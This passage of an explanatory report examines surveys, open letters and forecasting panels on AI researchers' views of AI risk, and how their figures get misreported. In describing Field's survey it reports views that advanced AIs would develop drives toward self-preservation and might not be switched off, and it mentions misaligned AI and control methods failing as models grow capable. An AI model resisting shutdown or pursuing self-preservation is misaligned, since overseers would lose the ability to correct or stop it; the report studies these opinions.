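What outsiders should believe depends heavily on why company researchers are more confident. If they have seen better evidence, everyone else should move towards their view. If people who were already confident are more likely to join these companies, or if employees benefit from being optimistic about progress, the gap is weak evidence about AI itself.

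Questioning the same researchers before and after they change employers could help separate self-selection from incentives. If people who join a frontier company become more confident only after they arrive, self-selection can't be the whole explanation. If they stay confident after leaving, when they no longer have a salary to protect, incentives become a less likely explanation. The four former company researchers in this study had mixed views, but they are too few to settle the matter.

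### Does knowing the arguments make people worried?

Researchers might also disagree because some have never come across the main arguments for worrying. Field (2025) explored this in an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most people on the list had published at NeurIPS. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

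The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The other cluster is the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, which holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

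The results show only that certain opinions tend to go together, although Field writes that experts fall into these two viewpoints. Many people held a mixture of the two. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to guard against it, so the 77% doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI experts are alarmed.

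Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. 21% said they knew it well or a fair amount about it. Field's summary says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which is too low, because another 16% knew a little about it and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term but knew nothing more.

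Respondents who knew these ideas were less likely to hold the "tool" view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

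The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it shows that about 5% of the variation in opinion is associated with familiarity.

A few safety specialists explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Going by the published averages, seven safety researchers rated the statement about turning AIs off, and none agreed with it. Of the about 26 people familiar with scalable oversight, four (about 15%) agreed. If all seven specialists were among the 26, leaving them out raises the share to four in 19, or 21%, which is still well below 41%.

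People can also know an idea without being familiar with the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14% of respondents must have agreed even though they had, at most, heard of the term.

Even a strong correlation between reading about AI safety and worrying about AI wouldn't show which came first, and the same problem applies to the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI. In a group of 100 researchers, 30 might be worried about AI. If 60% of the worried and 10% of the others read about AI safety, and the reading changes nobody's mind, 18 of the 25 readers (72%) will be worried, compared with 12 of the 75 non-readers (16%).

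Field tried to separate the two explanations with an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also too little to teach someone a field of research.

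The Harvard event had a clearer effect. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability after the talk and none gave a lower one. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This suggests that the arguments can raise the estimates of people who know little about the subject, at least in the short term. The evidence is limited because there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour.

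Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk were no more worried than newcomers. This may be only weak evidence against the idea that reading causes concern, because newcomers who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably more worried than most newcomers. That could hide a difference that exists among people in general.

A better test would survey several hundred new doctoral students in machine learning about AI risk, before most of them had strong views. The organisers would pay a randomly chosen half to take a course covering the best arguments on both sides, then survey everyone again a year later. A cheaper option is to survey the same researchers every year, which would at least show whether people usually read the arguments before or after they start to worry. Neither study could show that the arguments are correct, since bad arguments also persuade people.

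### What 103 volunteers can show

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is the newest survey of AI researchers' hopes and fears. According to Playtech, 48.5% of the 103 respondents expected AI to have a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity. About 29% expected a negative effect (19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative). The remaining 22% chose neither a positive nor a negative answer.

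Like other surveys, the poll found both hope and concern. More than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article on the French business technology site Alliancy. Asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 38% chose people misusing AI, 28% effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20% AI systems with the wrong goals.

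Besides the 39% who wanted frontier development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. The combined 55% accounts for the "more than half" that Sandle reported. It is also the better figure to compare with the 34% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' last round, because someone who wanted a pause would presumably have chosen "slower" there. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could reflect two years of news or who answered, as well as the difference in wording.

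If Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten points. That would put the share of researchers expecting a good effect between 39% and 58%, and the share wanting a slowdown or pause between 45% and 65%. So even a random poll of this size couldn't show that most researchers want a slowdown or pause. It could just barely show that more expect a good effect than a bad one, because that lead is 19 points and its margin of error is about 17.

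This margin makes the poll look more reliable than it is, because it covers only random sampling error. The respondents were volunteers, and Playtech doesn't say how many people Cybernews asked. Suppose 40% of all AI researchers want a slowdown or pause, but they are 1.8 times as likely as others to take part. About 55% of respondents will then want one. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error would shrink to one point, but the result would still be about 15 points too high.

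The 103 answers can show that certain views exist among people who publish on AI, and that these people disagree widely. For example, 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The wording of news reports matters here too. Alliancy's article opens by saying that nearly two-thirds of the researchers found it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. According to Playtech, the question was about an AI system able to improve itself. About half of those researchers called the threat only "somewhat plausible".

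### Signatures without a denominator

Signed statements have more signatories than most of these small surveys have respondents. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and business leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

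The sentence doesn't give a probability, so someone could sign it whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%. They could also still expect AI to do more good than harm, and the executives who signed continued to build AI.

A list of signatures also does not show what share of researchers agree with the statement. Survey organisers know how many people they asked, and respondents can disagree, whereas a statement records only the people who agree to sign. People who did not sign may disagree, think the text too weak, fear for their jobs or have never heard of it.

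Pollsters can turn a statement into a question and measure what share of people agree with it. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction sentence. So did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of the audience at the Harvard book talk before it began. The wording was the same each time. A list of supporters from any of these groups would have looked unanimous, because it would have left out everyone who didn't agree.

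The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that appeared on 28 July 2026, work at the companies that broad surveys of researchers tend to miss. It had 1,171 signatories within days and later listed 1,386, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, so optimists had no trouble signing.

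The signatories don't agree with each other, as The Decoder observed, and their comments show how much the statement left open. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, expected enormous benefits and wanted tools to pace only the riskiest abilities. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed about the problem but warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

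The count also depends heavily on a few employers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's staff made up nearly half of the list, which readers could easily mistake for the view of the whole industry.

The share of each company's staff who signed doesn't show whether Google's AI researchers were less supportive than OpenAI's. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000. On those figures, at least 3% of OpenAI's staff signed, and about 0.1% of Alphabet's. But many Alphabet employees don't work on frontier AI, and not everyone who signed is a researcher, since the list includes executives and policy staff.

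Employers' attitudes probably also affected the count. Anthropic publicly backed the petition, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names off the public list, so some may still have seen a risk in signing.

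An earlier statement, from October 2025, drew almost no support from the same companies. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was wide scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six signatories among Anthropic's current staff, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them from the leadership. Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* had 89 times as many signatories from Anthropic. Concern may well have grown in that time, but the counts don't measure by how much, because the later statement asked for much less and had the support of senior management.

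The signatures are still good evidence that at least 1,386 people were willing to endorse this request, many under their own names, which takes more commitment than ticking a box in an anonymous survey. That is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry about the pace of AI. To find out what share of staff agree, each company could ask all its researchers to vote anonymously for or against the same text, and publish how many took part.

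## Forecasting panels: how well do AI experts predict?

AI researchers' opinions about AI's impact are good evidence about that impact only if researchers can predict it. Experts in other fields have disappointing forecasting records. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going. Tetlock collected checkable forecasts from a wide range of political and economic experts and waited to see which came true. Harford writes that the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

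Tetlock later found that some people do forecast well, and called them superforecasters. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Tetlock now leads the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run two projects comparing superforecasters with experts on AI.

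### Four months of argument

The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of them specialists in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

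The institute wanted to pay participants for accuracy, but it couldn't wait until 2100 to check their forecasts. For questions about dates after 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring": participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. It also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Permanent disempowerment didn't count, so the 3% can't be compared with the 5% and 10% medians from the AI Impacts survey.

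Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of debate neither side had materially changed the other's views, although both had a financial reason to be persuasive. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

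Some participants gave simpler explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One doubted that slow, written comment threads were adequate, and another wondered whether putting people in teams of experts and superforecasters had made them stubborn.

A smaller project in 2023 makes poor communication a less likely explanation for the disagreement. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, each spent 25 to 100 hours on the question. They could summarise each other's arguments well, but the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

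The experts in the 2022 tournament weren't typical of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. People who agree to spend dozens of hours debating existential catastrophe may well have thought it a serious possibility beforehand.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew how the others thought. So the scores are weak evidence that the less worried side was right about AI.

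Even the superforecasters thought the risk mattered. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 with 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies, and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

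Most of these "AI experts" are not AI researchers in the sense used by AI Impacts. Of the 277 who answered the second round of questions, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Headlines about what LEAP's experts believe therefore mostly reflect the views of people who study AI's effects or work with it, rather than people who publish at NeurIPS.

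Panel members answer a new set of questions, or wave, about once a month and explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, experts took a median of 44 minutes per survey, nearly three times as long as respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Many of the answers will be known within a few years, so the institute can score the forecasts.

LEAP also tracks individual opinions by putting some questions to the same people more than once. In the first wave and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose slightly among experts who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters'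 average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The institute picked LEAP's experts rather than sampling them from a list, so we can't tell from their answers what share of all experts hold a view. It also initially reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a world of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked them to predict what the panel itself would say in 2030, which is not quite the same as predicting what would happen. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

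In LEAP's April and May 2026 wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. The experts' figure is close to the 56% Pew found in 2024, although the two groups of experts were chosen very differently. The public's figure is far above Pew's 17%, probably more because of who is on the panel than because public opinion changed. LEAP's public group is mostly unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier studies. The gap between superforecasters and experts could be due to chance, since the margin of error for the roughly 60 superforecasters is around 12 points.

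In the next wave, in May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the medians, along with the answers to a very similar question in the 2022 tournament. The 2026 figures come from the Greek business site Insider.gr, citing Bloomberg, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same expert medians for 2030 and 2050.

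| AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

For 2100, the tournament's AI experts gave a probability nearly six times as high as the superforecasters did, but in LEAP the experts' figure is only about twice as high. The gap shrank because the experts' estimate fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' hardly changed. The two projects probably chose different kinds of expert. AI experts in general are unlikely to have become so much less worried between 2022 and 2026, when AI Impacts found slightly more concern. The difference between "experts" and "superforecasters" may therefore depend as much on how the organisers recruit the experts as on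 any difference between knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting.

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the catastrophe had nearly four fewer years in which to happen. But probabilities this small are hard to tell apart, and the two estimates came from different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median forecast from the public only for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, experts 62% and superforecasters 70%. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about the deaths of hundreds of millions, but they thought this smaller disaster slightly more likely. Their low estimates of catastrophe therefore don't mean they are confident that AI will be safe.

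### Forecasts and outcomes

Some forecasts from the tournament and LEAP have now been tested, and nearly everyone underestimated how capable AI would become.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | LEAP experts, 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
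| AI solves an open maths problem of the difficulty of a Millennium Prize Problem | AI Impacts survey, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last of these is the most embarrassing for researchers. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, one of which people had solved. The median conference author expected AI to need about 30 years to solve something comparable, and it took less than two. The institute's panel did better in 2025 but was still too cautious. Its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven by 2040.

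In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Mostly, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

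Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. For example, he expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) than in Todd's ranking. The Ledger tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and by August 2026 four of the five it had settled were wrong. These included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger marks a prediction as missed if its deadline passes, while Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also picks the boldest claims, which are the most likely to fail. But five predictions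 are very few, and Todd's ranking is one person's reading of a short period in which AI happened to speed up. The most cautious group would have ranked first in a slower period.

AI experts don't always predict AI progress better than forecasters do. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held contests to predict how AI would score on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in the 2023 contest the forecasters underestimated progress and the experts underestimated it even more.

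Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, but this may partly reflect a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, which makes forecasts more accurate only when it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. On four AI questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. On green technology, though, experts were less accurate than superforecasters. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, but both groups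 expected faster progress than superforecasters did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple formula that assumed existing trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This favours surveys, which also combine many people's guesses.

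Forecasts of AI's effects on society have so far been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Even someone who correctly predicted the mathematics results would have been wrong to expect an immediate economic upheaval.

### From abilities to consequences

Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about human extinction. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that we can't find out who was right by waiting. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and if it doesn't, we learn little about who judged the risk well. Suppose one researcher gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first thought survival 90% likely and the second thought it 99.9% likely, so the outcome favours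 the second by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. That should barely change how much we trust one relative to the other.

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-term risk, so their track records don't help us decide whose long-term estimates to trust. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, and those answers could reveal a relationship that 38 questions were too few to show.

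Forecasting so far ahead is a problem for superforecasters in particular. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But in 2022, the year 2100 was more than 28,000 days away. Their skill may also depend on having similar past events to compare with, and there are none for machines more capable than people.

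AI researchers face a different difficulty, because knowing how a system works doesn't tell them what people will do with it. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 is one of the missed predictions in the Ledger. Few people knew more than Hinton about the image-recognition methods involved. But whether a hospital replaces its radiologists also depends on what else they do, who is liable for a missed tumour, and what patients will accept. Predicting whether AI will be good for humanity involves many more such questions, about laws, wars, companies and voters, and publishing a conference paper on training methods doesn't qualify someone to answer them.

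This leads some critics to reject the numbers altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that estimates of extinction risk are guesses that look like measurements, because no tested method produced them. One of its two writers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, objects to forecasts of extinction but not to all forecasts. He also advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. The criticism is right about the method. Sarma and colleagues likewise say that one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting is how few forecasts have known outcomes. But the criticism applies to an estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small.

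LEAP's question about a smaller disaster offers a partial solution. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that, if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance of its happening by 2035. By then it should be clearer whose view of how AI goes wrong was more accurate. Good forecasts of accidents that kill 50 people would still be only indirect evidence of good forecasts about the deaths of billions, because people respond to accidents. Some LEAP members wrote that an early disaster would lead governments to impose protections before a much larger one could occur.

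The danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes, and researchers' familiarity with the technology still gives them some advantage over most people in predicting that, though their forecasts have usually been too cautious. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of the 10%-of-humanity catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly by 2030. Someone who accepts both numbers, ignores the possibilities in between, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the overall risk at 4% (a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 2%). If she learns that AI is advancing faster than she thought and raises the 25% to 75%, her estimate doubles to 8%. So a group that underestimates AI's abilities will tend to underestimate the danger too, unless another mistake offsets the first.

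Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle the argument, however, because most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts was about what would happen after artificial general intelligence arrived. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that it would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

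Researchers' technical knowledge is relevant to only some steps in predicting whether AI will do more good than harm. If a researcher knows from her own experiments that a method for keeping models under control stops working as they become more capable, that is a good reason to take her seriously when she says the method will fail. But an economist or a former regulator might predict just as well whether companies would release such a model anyway, and whether governments would stop them. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, so technical training made little visible difference on the questions asked.

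## From individual answers to a claim of consensus

Most people see only one figure from a survey of AI researchers, such as "5%" or "half of experts", or a claim that the field agrees, rather than the individual answers. Writers can correctly derive several such figures from the same answers, and these can leave opposite impressions.

### Five answers, several headlines

Suppose five researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

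| Figure | Result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | What does the researcher in the middle think? |
| Mean | 15.2% | What is the risk if all five deserve equal trust? |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | How common is this level of concern? |
| Share giving 5% or less | 60% | How common are lower estimates? |

The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it describes the middle respondent's view well, but that view isn't necessarily the best estimate of the risk.

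The mean is more useful for decisions. Suppose a minister thinks that one of the five is right but has no idea which. She should give each of them a one-in-five chance of being right, which makes her own estimate of the probability of extinction 15.2%. But 12 of those 15.2 percentage points come from one researcher's answer (a fifth of 60%), and nobody in the group gave an answer close to 15%.

The share a writer reports depends on which answers the writer counts. Two of the five gave at least 10%, but only one gave more than 10%, so changing "at least" to "more than" halves the share. Playtech reported that "almost 40%" in the Cybernews poll wanted a slowdown, while Sandle reported "more than half" from the same poll by also counting people who wanted a pause.

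Some statisticians prefer another method, the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. To combine five forecasts, you convert each to odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability.

This method is sensitive to differences between small probabilities, which barely affect the ordinary mean. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 5.5% and their geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean hardly moves (5.05%), but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. That is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so confident, and a drawback if she was overconfident.

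The method fails when a researcher answers 0%. The odds for 0% are zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so the combined forecast for the five researchers is 0% whatever the other four answer. An analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number she chooses. The combined forecast is 5.8% if she chooses 1%, 3.7% if she chooses 0.1%, and about 1% if she chooses one in a million.

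An answer of 100% causes the opposite problem, because its odds are infinite. If a survey has answers of both 0% and 100%, the geometric mean of odds is undefined. Kauk reports that answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%, so calculating it for that question requires changing some of the answers first. Adamczewski had the same problem with the survey's date forecasts and decided that replacing extreme values was too subjective for a headline result.

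Writers also choose which question to report. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labour. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is 69 years earlier than the date for full automation, and none gave only the later date. Readers of those six articles wouldn't learn from them that the survey had produced a much later date for nearly the same milestone.

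### Medians that became something else

Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, gave 5% as the "mean prediction" for both the general and the 100-year versions of the extinction question, and IT Brew called the same 5% an "average estimate". The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. Calling 5% the mean makes researchers sound less worried than they were, and so does reading it as the share of researchers who fear extinction.

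Sarma and colleagues made the reverse mistake about dates. They say the median researcher gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but that year comes from the mean of everyone's forecasts.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts had put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10%. But Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 separate risks, and the panel gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The study gives no figure for the chance that at least one of the 24 would cause a catastrophe. On the panel's averages, that chance would be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 85%. The risks aren't independent, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, so the panel's answers don't show where the total would fall between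 21.5% and 85%.

In September 2026, a summary above an L.A. Times article said that "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity this decade at more than 10%. The article attributed the estimate to one researcher, Evan Hubinger, who was talking about the next ten years.

That week Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, claimed more broadly that "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon has worked at two of the leading companies and may well be right about many former colleagues. But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. Respondents to the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers often misjudged their colleagues' views, so even an insider's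 impression is a poor substitute for a survey.

### Agreement about what?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) is a significant threat that should be addressed. Part of its evidence is that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Most respondents (62%) gave it a lower chance.

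They could have made a better case from the same survey. In it, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Even these are majorities rather than a broad consensus, and neither question was specifically about misaligned AI.

Scher and colleagues also quote the October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The same standard should apply to a claim of consensus that AI is dangerous. If 38% is enough for that claim, then 38% agreeing that superintelligence would be safe should be enough to lift the ban, which the signatories surely did not intend.

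Researchers don't agree on a number. The middle 90% of answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The mean answer has a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points, which can be mistaken for agreement, but that margin describes how precisely the survey measured the average, not how close people's answers were to it. Adamczewski adds that when answers depend so heavily on wording, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

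There is more agreement that good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought so, and 56% of Pew's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

On policy, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 wanted more safety research, though they split almost evenly over the pace of development. Researchers can want more safety research without agreeing on how large the risk is. One who puts it at 1% and one who puts it at 30% may both think the field does too little, but they would probably disagree about how much more it should do, which the question didn't cover.

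The most widely shared view may be that the risk is not negligible. At least three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or more, going by the lower quartile that Hanania reports for December 2024. This is closer to the usual meaning of consensus than anything the surveys found at the 10% level, although only one in ten of those invited replied.

No particular percentage turns a majority into a scientific consensus, and the reasons for agreement matter as much as the share. Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Their agreement carries weight partly because it rests on several kinds of evidence that can be checked against each other, including temperature records, satellite measurements and the physics of carbon dioxide. A large majority can be wrong when the evidence is thin. Most geologists rejected the idea of moving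 continents for decades, then changed their minds in the 1960s when studies of the ocean floor supported it.

Little evidence of this kind supports estimates of extinction risk. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. By that standard, a 10% estimate would be a shared judgement rather than a scientific finding even if nine in ten researchers agreed on it.

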